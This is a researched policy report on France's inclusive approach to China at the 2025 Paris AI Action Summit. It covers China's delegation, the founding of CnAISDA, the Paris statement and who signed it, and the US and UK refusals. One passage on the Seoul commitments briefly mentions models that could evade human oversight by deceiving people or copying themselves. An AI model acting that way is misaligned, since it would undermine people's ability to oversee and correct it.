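# France's inclusive approach to China at the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

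## The earlier AI summits and the agenda France set for Paris

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit (the Paris summit) at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Heads of state and government met with company executives, researchers and civil society groups to discuss artificial intelligence (AI). China sent a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, as special representative of President Xi Jinping. China signed the summit's non-binding closing text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (the Paris statement), but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. A dispute followed over whether President Emmanuel Macron had given up the meeting's original purpose, safety, by opening it to more countries and subjects.

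### China at Bletchley and Seoul

The Paris summit was the third in a series of intergovernmental AI summits. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. The series began with a narrow focus on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the serious harm that could follow if people misuse these models or lose control of them. Work to prevent that harm is called AI safety.

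China's participation in the AI summits was disputed from the start. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, describes "fierce opposition" to including China at Bletchley. China still sent a group of academics led by a vice minister of science and technology, and it signed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" research network on frontier AI safety. At the same summit, the British and American governments launched the first two AI safety institutes, national bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.

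Sources disagree about whether China attended the Seoul summit. *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025), an analysis of French strategy, says that China was absent. But according to *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release that the UK government issued as co-host on the summit's last day, Chinese representatives from government, universities, civil society and leading companies took part in person and joined that day's discussions on safety. The confusion may have arisen because the Chinese government signed none of the summit's texts.

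| Seoul text | Who adopted it | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration (leaders' session) | 10 countries and the European Union | Did not sign |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, annexed to the Declaration | The same 10 countries and the European Union | Did not sign |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the European Union | Did not sign |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies | A Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed |

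The Statement of Intent had the most lasting effect on China's position. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders agreed to coordinate their scientific work on safety, which led to the plan for a network of AI safety institutes. The US Commerce Department first convened the network in San Francisco in November 2024. It had ten initial members: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Canada and Kenya. Some Chinese experts joined individual meetings, but China was not a formal member.

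It is unclear why China had no such institute. DigiChina reported several guesses circulating at the time: bureaucratic friction may have slowed China in setting one up, the organisers may have preferred "like-minded" partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. China presented its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), only days before the Paris summit. Until then, China had taken part in the summits but not in the technical work between them.

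The Seoul summit also left France with specific work to finish. The companies behind the Frontier AI Safety Commitments promised to publish, before the Paris summit, safety frameworks explaining how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. The UK government described these frameworks as setting thresholds of risk beyond which a company would not release a model. In a statement that France signed, the ministers set out to develop shared thresholds for governments and to have proposals ready to discuss before Paris. A model would cross such a threshold if, without safeguards, it could give meaningful help to someone building chemical or biological weapons. They also named models that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or by copying themselves without human direction.

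### Macron's reasons for changing the subject

The South Korean hosts had already moved the summit slightly away from safety by dropping the word from its name and adding innovation and inclusion as aims. France went much further. Seven months before the Paris summit, Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for AI and the summit's chief organiser, told the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast that the word "safety" "has a tendency to focus on the risks", which she thought held people back. The new name used "action" to show that governments were "not just meeting to meet". She also doubted that talk of frontier models and adversarial testing meant much to ordinary citizens, and wanted the summit to show what AI could do for cancer detection, schools and climate change.

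On safety, Bouverot wanted to take stock of existing promises and saw no need for more voluntary commitments. When her interviewer objected that nobody checks voluntary promises, she largely agreed and said the way forward was to set standards and have companies publish how they measured up. She told French Tech Journal's *Special Envoy* that "we need to do everything we can to mitigate the risks" and just as much to steer AI towards good outcomes. So France still thought the risks mattered but no longer wanted to organise the whole meeting around them.

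Much of the thinking behind this appears in the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), a report to the government from a panel that Bouverot co-chaired. The commission said people should be vigilant about AI but not afraid of it. It sorted the dangers into risks of imperfection (wrong or biased results), risks of malicious use, and systemic risks such as the concentration of AI in a few hands. It considered a threat to humanity "still hypothetical" and said this could not be the "alpha and omega" of policy, although the threat did justify giving France the means to test the most advanced systems. Citing a study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, it also found that generative AI models up to early 2024 made biological weapons no easier to produce than an online search did. Two months after the report, France signed the Seoul text that treated this same danger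 as a reason for common thresholds.

In *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Pouget (2024) concluded from the report that the commissioners largely dismissed extreme risks as hype. In his reading, they also suspected that these risks served to justify rules newcomers could not afford, benefiting dominant, mostly American companies. His main example was a US order that required providers of computing power to tell the government when foreigners trained powerful models. He wrote that the commissioners saw this order as a way to slow foreign competitors and entrench American domination.

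In its report, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission called for vigilance and public testing. It was also worried about market concentration. It noted that one US company held 80% of the market for designing the graphics processors AI depends on, and that three US companies held two-thirds of the market for data centres. One remedy it proposed was open models, which others can download, inspect and adapt. Outsiders can find faults in these models, and new companies can build on them without paying to train their own. The commission judged that open models posed no significant additional risk compared with closed ones.

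This argument also suited French industry. Mistral AI, the country's best-known AI company, had built its strategy around open models, and France had tried to weaken the European Union's planned rules for powerful systems, partly out of concern for Mistral. Pouget thought the case for openness could appeal to many countries that worried more about missing out on AI than about its risks. But he warned that France would have to convince them it was not simply protecting its own would-be champions.

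### A "third way", with India as co-chair

Macron wanted to reduce dependence on American companies without turning towards China. He has long argued for a European "third way" between the two powers, and at the time of the Paris summit he extended the idea to India. Tiwari's *A 'Third Way' in AI Innovation* quotes him telling the Indian news outlet Firstpost, "We respect and want to work with the U.S. and China," and adding that France wanted "to depend on no one". He spoke of French and Indian language models, data centres and applications, and called India a "training superpower" that produced over a million engineers a year.

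Besides co-chairing the summit, India sat on the steering committee and in all five working groups, and co-chaired the group on international governance. Neuillé sees the choice of India as a way to give emerging countries more say, and as part of a balancing strategy in which France kept channels open to China while relying on the United States for chips and investment. A complete break with either power would have damaged that strategy.

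The French Artificial Intelligence Commission had described a similar position for France, as a "point of equilibrium" amid US-Chinese competition. It wanted France to use the summit to found a World AI Organization with the power to set binding standards. Yet the founding members were to be "a coalition of like-minded countries", a phrase that does not obviously include China. The summit's organisers dropped the plan. Their *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* rejects a single governance initiative and proposes to coordinate the existing ones.

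### Five themes and a much larger meeting

Preparations ran through five working groups, which became the five themes of the summit:

- Public interest AI: a new platform to support open data, models and tools that any country could reuse.
- Future of work: a network of observatories to follow the effects of AI on jobs, and more discussion between employers and unions.
- Innovation and culture: faster adoption of AI, together with copyright, reliable news and the environmental cost of computing.
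- Trust in AI: safety and security, including cyberattacks, malicious use and the manipulation of information.
- Global governance: a survey of the many existing initiatives and a search for a framework to connect them.

AI safety, the whole subject at Bletchley, now fell mainly under the fourth theme. More than 20 states, about 30 companies and some 50 civil society organisations worked on it. The group's published programme included a review of the companies' voluntary commitments but did not mention loss of human control, which the ministers at Seoul had listed among the severe risks. Critics of the summit later emphasised this change in priorities.

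Attendance also grew. The British had capped Bletchley at 100 people from 30 countries, mostly those with more advanced AI, while Paris drew more than 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by the Washington think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies). CSIS judged that the larger attendance made agreement much harder to reach but helped Macron with another goal, attracting money to French AI. France announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion.

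### What France meant by "inclusive"

In her introduction to the AI Action Summit press kit, Bouverot wrote, "Inclusiveness has been the watchword in preparing this event." Inclusiveness referred to several things, some of which had little to do with China.

The organisers counted only seven countries, including France, that took part in all the major international AI initiatives, and 119 that took part in none. China was in neither group, because it had signed the Bletchley Declaration but was outside the G7, whose work on AI the organisers counted among these initiatives. The figures supported giving poorer and smaller states a say, but they have little bearing on China, which already had some of the world's leading AI companies.

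Inclusion also meant access to the technology. In the Washington AI Network interview, Bouverot said that AI should not be a conversation only for "the happy few". She wanted to include people in Africa, Latin America, Southeast Asia and the parts of Europe without a strong technology sector, and promised them help with computing power, data and training. In his press kit editorial, Macron made the same promise more broadly: "We can and must build artificial intelligence systems that serve everyone". According to Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale* (2026), Bouverot presented AI at the New Delhi summit a year later as a worldwide change and not the privilege of a few nations or corporations.

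The Paris organisers wanted all leaders to be able to raise all their concerns, from disinformation to market concentration, and brought more than 700 people and organisations into the working groups. This breadth probably made the agenda easier for China to accept than one devoted to frontier risks, though no French official seems to have given that as a motive.

French officials appear to have given no public reason for including China in particular. The press kit names China once as a participant, listing it between the United States and "the major emerging countries" among those with which the summit would allow a dialogue. Bouverot said in 2024 that France wanted to work with all countries. Macron's remark to Firstpost about working with both powers comes closest to a reason, but he was explaining French independence, not the guest list. France and China had issued a joint declaration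 on AI governance in May 2024, and Pouget observed that Beijing found Paris a more reliable and less judgmental partner than Washington or Brussels. China had also attended both earlier summits, so inviting it again continued an existing practice, and the French may have felt no need to justify it.

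## The invitation to China and the delegation that came

China's involvement in the Paris summit began with Xi Jinping's state visit to France in May 2024, nine months before the summit opened. Xi and Macron issued four joint statements during the visit. In the one on AI and global governance, China offered to attend the summit and help prepare it.

### The declaration of May 2024

The Chinese text of the AI declaration, published by Kankanews as *中华人民共和国和法兰西共和国关于人工智能和全球治理的联合声明* (2024), has ten points. In it, Xi and Macron promised effective measures against AI's potential and existing risks. They wanted governance flexible enough for a fast-changing technology and welcomed the Bletchley Declaration. They expected much of the international work to go through the United Nations.

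The two presidents agreed to help developing countries strengthen their defences against cyber threats, including those connected with AI. They also supported capacity-building, which means helping these countries acquire the skills, data and computing power to build and use AI.

In the sixth point, China said it was willing to take part in the French summit "and its preparatory work", and invited France to the World AI Conference in Shanghai that summer and its high-level meeting on governance. Macron confirmed his invitation to China at the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024, saying, "I have invited India, China, the United States and the major countries involved," as quoted in The Connexion's *Trump and Musk invited to an AI summit in France, says Macron*.

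Every theme of the Paris summit has some counterpart in the declaration:

| Theme of the Paris summit | What Xi and Macron had agreed in May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Public interest AI | AI must serve the public interest, including in health, education and farming |
| Future of work | Both countries would study how AI changes jobs and protect workers from its risks |
| Innovation and culture | AI should respect many languages and cultures, and governance should protect people whose works it uses |
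| Trust in AI | AI systems should be safe, reliable and trustworthy |
| Global governance | Existing frameworks should work together, building on the UN's efforts |

China had endorsed something under each heading well before its envoy arrived. This helps explain why it could accept the French programme so easily, though it does not prove that the two governments planned the agenda together. The declaration does not cover frontier AI, model testing or loss of human control, which were the subjects of the Seoul text that France signed about two weeks later.

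### DeepSeek and the absent founder

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, an open model that rivalled leading American systems at a reported fraction of their cost. The French presidency then tried to bring the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to Paris. On 4 February Rojas (2025) reported for the news agency AFP, in *U.S. Vice President JD Vance to attend French AI summit*, that there were "talks" on hosting him. Liang had been invited by the time the summit opened, but according to the business news service EnterpriseAM, he did not attend.

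French officials admired DeepSeek's open-source approach more than the model itself. At a hearing on 5 February, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), the left-wing deputy Sophia Chikirou asked why France had not blocked DeepSeek as Italy had. Bouverot replied that the company had shown open source to be a cheaper and more agile route for newcomers, and that Mistral had chosen the same route. But she wanted France to develop models that respected French values, unlike DeepSeek, which could give slanted answers to some political questions. Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser speaking in a personal capacity, doubted that the model was fully open because the company had not published all its data. He also warned that open source could serve political or strategic ends.

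On the eve of the summit, Macron told the public television channel France 2 that France had no plan to ban DeepSeek for the moment, according to *Macron unveils 109 billion-euro AI investment for France* (2025), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. Global Times' *AI Action Summit kicks off in Paris with aim of harnessing potential* (2025) quotes him more fully: he did not think it "appropriate to ban a technology because of its country of origin", and said France did not share the American approach. Chinese media gave the remark prominence, but Storyboard18's *French President Emmanuel Macron rules out banning China's DeepSeek* (2025), an Indian report of his position, adds that France would carefully evaluate non-European technologies, especially in critical sectors.

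### Zhang Guoqing, not Ding Xuexiang

Early press reports named another Chinese vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, as the envoy. Both AFP and AP's *US Vice President JD Vance will attend AI summit in Paris* (2025) did so on 4 February, though AP noted that the list of leading participants was not yet official. On 7 February the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *President Xi Jinping's Special Representative and Vice Premier of the State Council* (2025) that Zhang Guoqing would travel to France from 9 to 12 February. Africanews's *Paris AI summit kicks off this week* (2025) still named Ding on the day the summit opened. Neither government appears to have explained the difference. Beijing may have changed its choice, or the first reports may have been wrong.

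Zhang is a member of the Political Bureau, one of the Communist Party's highest bodies, and the vice premier responsible for industry, information technology and workplace safety. Geopolitechs' *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), an article from a publication on Chinese technology policy, traces his interest in AI through years of visits to factories and laboratories. On a tour of Anhui province in April 2024, he called for "the deep integration of AI with manufacturing". Geopolitechs concluded that he saw AI mainly in terms of industrial development. This made him a natural choice for a summit about adoption, though perhaps a less obvious one for a discussion of extreme risks.

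Zhang was also far more senior than China's representative at Bletchley, Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology. The BBC, in *World leaders set to vie for AI domination at Paris summit*, recalled "whispers" that the British had kept Wu at a distance for national security reasons. Zhang came to Paris as a special representative, a title for envoys who speak for China's president and not only for a ministry. Nick Reiners of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, told AP that the choice of Zhang signalled that Xi wanted a bigger role in AI governance as Trump pulled back (published in the Macau Daily Times as *Trump's AI ambition and China's DeepSeek overshadow an AI summit in Paris*, 2025). Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian gave a more modest explanation, presenting the visit as a step in carrying out the declaration of May 2024.

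The speech was cautious. According to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), Zhang told the summit that China would work with others to promote development, safeguard security and share the achievements of AI. He called for AI "for good", more cooperation on innovation, wider benefits and better global governance. He invited developers to a conference in Shanghai later in February, and recalled the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that Xi had proposed in October 2023. In Xinhua's account, Zhang made no new commitment on safety and did not discuss frontier AI.

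Zhang met Macron on 10 February. He conveyed greetings from Xi and said China was ready to carry out what the two presidents had agreed. Macron, again according to Xinhua, thanked Xi for sending a special representative, reaffirmed that France "firmly upholds strategic autonomy" and said it was willing to strengthen dialogue and cooperation with China on peace, stability and global challenges. Xinhua's report mentions no agreement on AI. France does not appear to have published its own account of the meeting, so both sides' words come from China's state news agency, which had an interest in stressing French independence from Washington. The remark about autonomy is plausible, since Macron had said much the same to Firstpost.

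### CnAISDA, a network in place of an institute

The government delegation kept a low profile, according to the Geopolitechs writer, who attended several side events. Chinese academics were more visible, largely because they used the week to launch CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the most detailed account of CnAISDA and draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language sources.

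CnAISDA brings together institutions that already worked on AI:

- Tsinghua University in Beijing, which provides the network's address and telephone number as well as many of its experts.
- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, two leading research centres.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body that also evaluates AI systems.
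- The China Center for Information Industry Development, which sits under the industry ministry and had played only a small part in international AI policy.

Singer and colleagues found the last of these the most surprising. They suggest it may provide administrative support, or represent industry's interests alongside members more concerned with safety.

CnAISDA mainly represents China in discussions abroad. It does not test models itself, but some of its members do, including on whether a model would help a user make dangerous chemicals. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs and the network's main public voice, said in Paris that China had chosen a network so that everyone could take part and share knowledge. Singer and colleagues add the political reason that the government did not have to pick a winner among competing institutions. The structure alone does not make CnAISDA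 unusual, since Canada and France had also built their institutes out of existing bodies.

Its lack of resources is a more serious limit. Geopolitechs described it as a loose network with no secretariat or executive body. Months later, the three Carnegie researchers reported in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that it still had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. An official from China's main economic planning agency had publicly confirmed that the government backed it, but their formal relationship remained unclear. Singer and colleagues think the government probably backed it mostly to take part in international discussions, and less out of worry about catastrophic risk.

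Still, in their founding document, the network's founders called for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, an idea similar to the shared thresholds planned at Seoul. So the Chinese presence in Paris was not only about development, even if Zhang's speech gave that impression.

### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio on open models

On 10 February, Fu Ying shared a stage with Yoshua Bengio at a side event hosted by the Tony Blair Institute, a London-based policy organisation. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by 96 experts of what advanced AI can do and what harm it may cause. *Paris AI Summit* (Kleinman, 2025), an account by the BBC's technology editor, describes Fu making fun of the report to Bengio's face. Her own institute at Tsinghua published a politer version, *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI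 Safety and Governance* (Tsinghua CISS, 2025), in which she says that the report received much attention in China and quotes a line from it with approval.

They disagreed about open models. Fu accepted that these carry risks but argued that openness helps people find and fix safety flaws quickly. She was more worried about the complete opacity of some large companies' models. Bengio answered that bad actors could misuse open systems, though he agreed that openness made problems easier to identify. Anyone able to inspect and adapt a model may use that access to repair it or to remove its safeguards. The two did not settle whether the benefit or the risk is greater.

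The French Artificial Intelligence Commission had made much the same case for openness, which suited both DeepSeek and Mistral commercially. Bouverot's remarks about DeepSeek's political answers show the limits of this common interest.

Fu also described geopolitical interference as itself a safety problem. She blamed the United States for damaging the atmosphere for cooperation by trying to block China's technological progress. If countries stayed at odds and used advanced AI against each other, she said, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". This is a serious argument about racing and mistrust, but it places most of the responsibility on Washington.

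### New company signatures

According to Geopolitechs, two more Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, followed Zhipu AI in joining the Frontier AI Safety Commitments around the time of the summit, as did the American companies Nvidia and Magic. The organisers added the new names to the official website two days before the summit without announcing them. This fit Bouverot's view that the world needed no more voluntary commitments, but it meant that hardly anyone noticed one of the few concrete Chinese steps on frontier safety. Baidu and Lenovo joined the new coalition for sustainable AI, which France was promoting much more actively.

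In their AI Frontiers article, written after the Shanghai conference of July 2025, the Carnegie researchers found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, although they called compliance patchy worldwide. They saw more activity inside China, where 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had signed domestic commitments in December 2024 that were closely modelled on those from Seoul. But DeepSeek did not take part when companies renewed these commitments in Shanghai under CnAISDA's name.

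### What France and China gained

China gained mainly in standing. Its presence at Bletchley had been contentious, but in Paris the French president received its envoy and thanked Xi for sending him. This mattered to Chinese participants, who, Geopolitechs reports, believed that Washington had long tried to isolate China from AI governance and that the network of safety institutes was setting standards for testing models without China. The summit gave them a large international audience for their own counterpart to the network, and Beijing gave up little in return, because Zhang took on no specific obligations.

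Zhang's visit made France's promise of an inclusive summit more credible and Macron's "third way" more concrete, because he could receive a Chinese vice premier and an American vice president at the same meeting. The American, JD Vance, nevertheless used his speech to warn against authoritarian partners. There is less evidence that France gained economically from China. Macron told France 2 that the €109 billion of planned investment would come from the United Arab Emirates, large American and Canadian funds, and French companies. He did not name China as a source, and Liang did not attend the summit.

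The visit also did little to bring the two sides' policies closer. Vance's attack on European regulation surprised some Chinese participants, who had assumed that Washington and Brussels agreed on AI safety, and a few saw an opening for China in Europe. According to Geopolitechs, most remained sceptical because of the deep differences in ideology and policy between China and the European Union.

### The joint statement of December 2025

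Macron made a state visit to China from 3 to 5 December 2025. In their talks, Xi called for closer cooperation on AI, digital trade, green energy and biotechnology, according to MLex's *China, France eye closer cooperation on digital trade, new energy, AI* (2025), which summarised a Chinese official statement. Xi spoke mainly about business opportunities and market access.

The two presidents' agreement on global governance barely mentioned AI. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement Between the People's Republic of China and the French Republic* (2025) cites the AI declaration of May 2024 in its opening paragraph, but none of its five points mentions AI. They cover the United Nations, reform of international institutions and trade, China's Global Governance Initiative, the world economy, and the two countries' plans for 2026. France was to hold the G7 presidency that year,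 and China was to host APEC, the forum of Pacific economies. France wanted to involve China and other major emerging countries, along with the International Monetary Fund, in a coordinated response to weak growth and economic imbalances.

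## The Paris statement: what it says, who signed and who refused

France published the Paris statement on 11 February 2025, the last day of the summit. The text has six numbered paragraphs and is not legally binding. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that member states voted unanimously on the evening of 6 February to endorse it, so governments had probably settled the wording before the summit opened.

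### Priorities and promises

A footnote to the French presidency's English version, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), limits the text to "civil applications and use of AI only". The footnote describes this limit, which leaves out military AI, as the approach of the earlier summits. Within it, the signatories set six priorities:

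- Make AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides.
- Ensure that AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy.
- Help innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration.
- Encourage uses of AI that are good for jobs and sustainable growth.
- Make AI sustainable "for people and the planet".
- Strengthen international cooperation, to coordinate governance.

The concrete actions are fewer. Nine countries (Kenya, Germany, Chile, Finland, Slovenia, France, Nigeria, Morocco and India) launched a platform and incubator for public interest AI, to support shared work on data, models, auditing, computing power and skills. The signatories welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency to track AI's energy use. They also recognised the need for a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs. The text sets no budget or deadline for any of these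 actions.

The signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to two UN projects, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Both come from the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly had already adopted.

The statement has one short paragraph on safety. In it, the signatories accept that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and "note" the voluntary commitments launched there. They promise only to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information and to continue work on transparency. The text does not mention frontier AI, loss of human control or the shared risk thresholds that ministers had planned at Seoul.

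### What China signed

Much of the text suited China. The signatories stress the urgent need to help developing countries build capacity, a cause that China had promoted at the United Nations. According to CGTN's *Fu Ying says international cooperation only viable way to keep AI power*, the General Assembly adopted a China-led resolution on the subject by consensus on 1 July 2024, with the support of more than 140 countries. The signatories also favour open AI models, which fits DeepSeek's strategy, and the qualifier "in compliance with countries frameworks" leaves each government free to apply its own rules.

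The signatories say they look forward to the "2025 World AI Conference" as one of the next milestones. The full English text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) gives no city, but this is almost certainly the annual Shanghai meeting of the same name, to which China had invited France in May 2024. The statement gave this Chinese event the same standing as a UN summit and a UNESCO forum, which it lists in the same sentence.

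Other passages are less typical of Chinese proposals. The signatories want an approach that makes AI "human rights based", and they call for global reflection on human rights law, gender equality and linguistic diversity. They also acknowledge the work of the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe, none of which includes China, but do not mention Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative.

These were small concessions. The human rights phrase is part of a list of adjectives, and the statement neither defines it nor provides a way to check whether a government lives up to it. China's signature is therefore weak evidence that it had moved towards the European view of rights, and better evidence that it wanted a place in the process. Fortune (2025) likewise reported that Zhang said China wanted to help set global AI rules. China was also not among the nine founders of the public interest platform,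 the most concrete project in the text.

### Why the number of signatories varies

The French presidency issued two different lists of signatories. The first, attached to the English version of the statement, has 73 lines. Of these, 58 are for countries, but Estonia appears twice, so the list names only 57 countries, and it omits Cambodia. The other lines are for international organisations and private or academic bodies, including the AI company Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po. The French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), lists Estonia once, adds Cambodia and leaves out the private bodies.

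The published figures mostly follow from these lists:

- 58 is the number of countries on the cleaner list, and the figure that Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* attributes to the Élysée.
- 60 adds the European Union and the African Union Commission to those countries.
- 61 matches neither list. CSIS applied it to "countries and regional blocs", Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* to countries alone, and Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) to countries before adding the two unions.
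- 64, the figure in HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, probably comes from the longer list. Its first 64 lines are the 58 country lines, with the duplicate, and six international bodies: UNESCO, the UN, the European Commission, the African Union Commission, the OECD and the Council of Europe.

The Élysée also said on the day that more countries might still sign, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025), so some reporters may have counted at different times. The safest figure is 58 countries, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. China is on both lists.

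### Britain's reasons

The United Kingdom objected that the text was too weak. CSIS reports that a government spokesperson told the Financial Times the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". According to The Wire, Downing Street also said it had been unable to agree on all parts of the declaration. A spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer told Computer Weekly only that Britain would sign what was in its national interest.

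The complaint has some basis in the text. The signatories use the paragraph on governance mostly to take note of work going on elsewhere, and they do not discuss cyberattacks or biological weapons. The exclusion of military AI is a less convincing explanation if the earlier summits, including Britain's, also excluded it.

Some doubted Britain's official reasons for refusing to sign. Jeni Tennison, director of the non-profit Connected by Data, told Computer Weekly that it was unclear whether Britain disliked any particular passage or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, said the refusal risked undercutting the country's credibility on safe and trustworthy AI.

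### America's reasons and Vance's speech

The US government did not immediately explain its refusal. CSIS says it reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental problems. All of these appear in the text, starting with the title. Britain's complaint was nearly the opposite, since it wanted more substance on governance while the United States apparently wanted less international governance. None of the reported American objections concerned China's signature.

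China did come into Vance's speech on 11 February, though Mobile World Live's *VP Vance comes out fighting on AI threats* points out that he never named it. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he began by saying that he had not come to talk about AI safety but about "AI opportunity". He then made four points:

- American AI should remain the world's "gold standard", with the United States as the preferred partner of other countries.
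- Excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off.
- AI should be free of ideological bias, and American AI should not become a tool of censorship.
- AI should make workers more productive, not replace them.

He criticised two European laws in particular, the Digital Services Act on online content and the General Data Protection Regulation on personal data. He also argued that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether those rules would protect the public or the company. Pouget had found much the same suspicion in the French commission's report.

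Vance's warning about authoritarian regimes was the most direct objection to France's approach. He said that some of them had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and that Washington would block such efforts. He told "our international friends here today" that partnering with such regimes "never pays off in the long-term". He cited subsidised security cameras and 5G equipment, and argued that countries that bought them were "chaining" themselves to "an authoritarian master" that would seize their information infrastructure.

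Vance's remark was awkward for Macron, who had received Zhang the day before. But Vance was arguing about dependence on foreign technology, and the Paris statement commits no country to buy or use anything Chinese. His comparison with 5G equipment also fits an AI service that runs on a foreign company's computers better than an open model that users run on their own computers. He did not make this distinction or address the case for talking to a rival about shared risks, which Fu Ying had made in Paris the previous day.

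### The French reply

According to DW, Macron answered on regulation in his closing address, saying that he too wanted to cut red tape, but that AI needed rules so that people would trust it and not reject it as unreliable. "We need a trustworthy AI," he said. Vance did not hear this because he had left after his own speech. He also missed the next speech, by Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission.

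The coverage of the summit includes no direct French answer to Vance's warning about authoritarian partners. Macron came close when he told France 2 that a technology's country of origin was no reason to ban it, but he said this before Vance spoke.

Macron returned to the argument a year later in New Delhi. In Digital Watch's transcript, *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026), he says that "some misinformed friends" were wrong to think Europe "blindly focused on regulation", and describes Europe as a safe space for innovation and investment. He also mentions Stargate, an American plan for AI infrastructure, alongside China's DeepSeek, and argues that "hegemony from any quarter is not a fatality", meaning it is not inevitable. This suggests a reply to Vance, that France saw the danger in dependence on either power rather than in contact with China. But that reply does not address Vance's point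 that an authoritarian supplier might bring risks an American one would not.

### An alliance of democracies

Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde directs research on the geopolitics of technology at Ifri, a French foreign policy institute. She told Coffey, in *AI showcase pays off for France, but US tech scepticism endures*, that the Élysée had wanted "an alliance of democracies" to support a text that put human rights at the centre of AI development. She therefore saw the absence of the United States and the United Kingdom as "a slap in the face for French diplomacy". She had expected the American refusal, given the statement's vocabulary, but found the British one more surprising because the Bletchley Declaration had gone in roughly the same direction.

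This is one analyst's account of French intentions, and no published French document confirms it. It is hard to reconcile with Macron's personal invitation to China, though it resembles the "coalition of like-minded countries" that the French Artificial Intelligence Commission had proposed. France may have wanted both a text written in the language of democracies and as many other signatures as possible.

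If so, it partly succeeded. All 27 EU members signed, as did Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India. Eight of the ten founding members of the network of AI safety institutes also signed, but the two that refused had created the first such institutes.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the next summit from 16 to 20 February 2026, and China, the United Kingdom and the United States all endorsed its closing text, the New Delhi declaration. The official list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) includes these three among 90 countries, along with the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Early reports gave a total of 88, which was the number of countries and organisations when the summit adopted the text on 21 February, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration*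 (2026). Others joined later. Of the 58 countries that signed in Paris, 51 also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand were among the seven that did not.

China sent a less senior representative to a later summit than it had sent to Paris. Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the plenary session, according to Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance (I-AIIG, 2026). He held the same rank as China's representative at Bletchley. Chen presented Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and promoted the UN resolution on capacity-building. Liang Zheng, a Tsinghua expert, took part in a working group and made recommendations on the final documents.

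The contrast between the lower rank and Zhang's visit suggests that Beijing cared about its relationship with France as well as about AI. The lower rank does not necessarily mean that China had lost interest in the AI summits, since a Chinese expert had helped to prepare this one.

The New Delhi declaration keeps many of the Paris themes but drops much of the language to which the United States had reportedly objected:

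| Subject | Paris statement | New Delhi declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | AI should be "human rights based" | No mention |
| United Nations | Support for a global dialogue and a scientific panel | No mention |
| Earlier AI summits | Praise for Bletchley and Seoul | No mention |
| Safety | Benefits depend on "Trust and Safety" | "Secure and trusted AI", without the word "safety" |
| Market concentration | Something to avoid | No mention |
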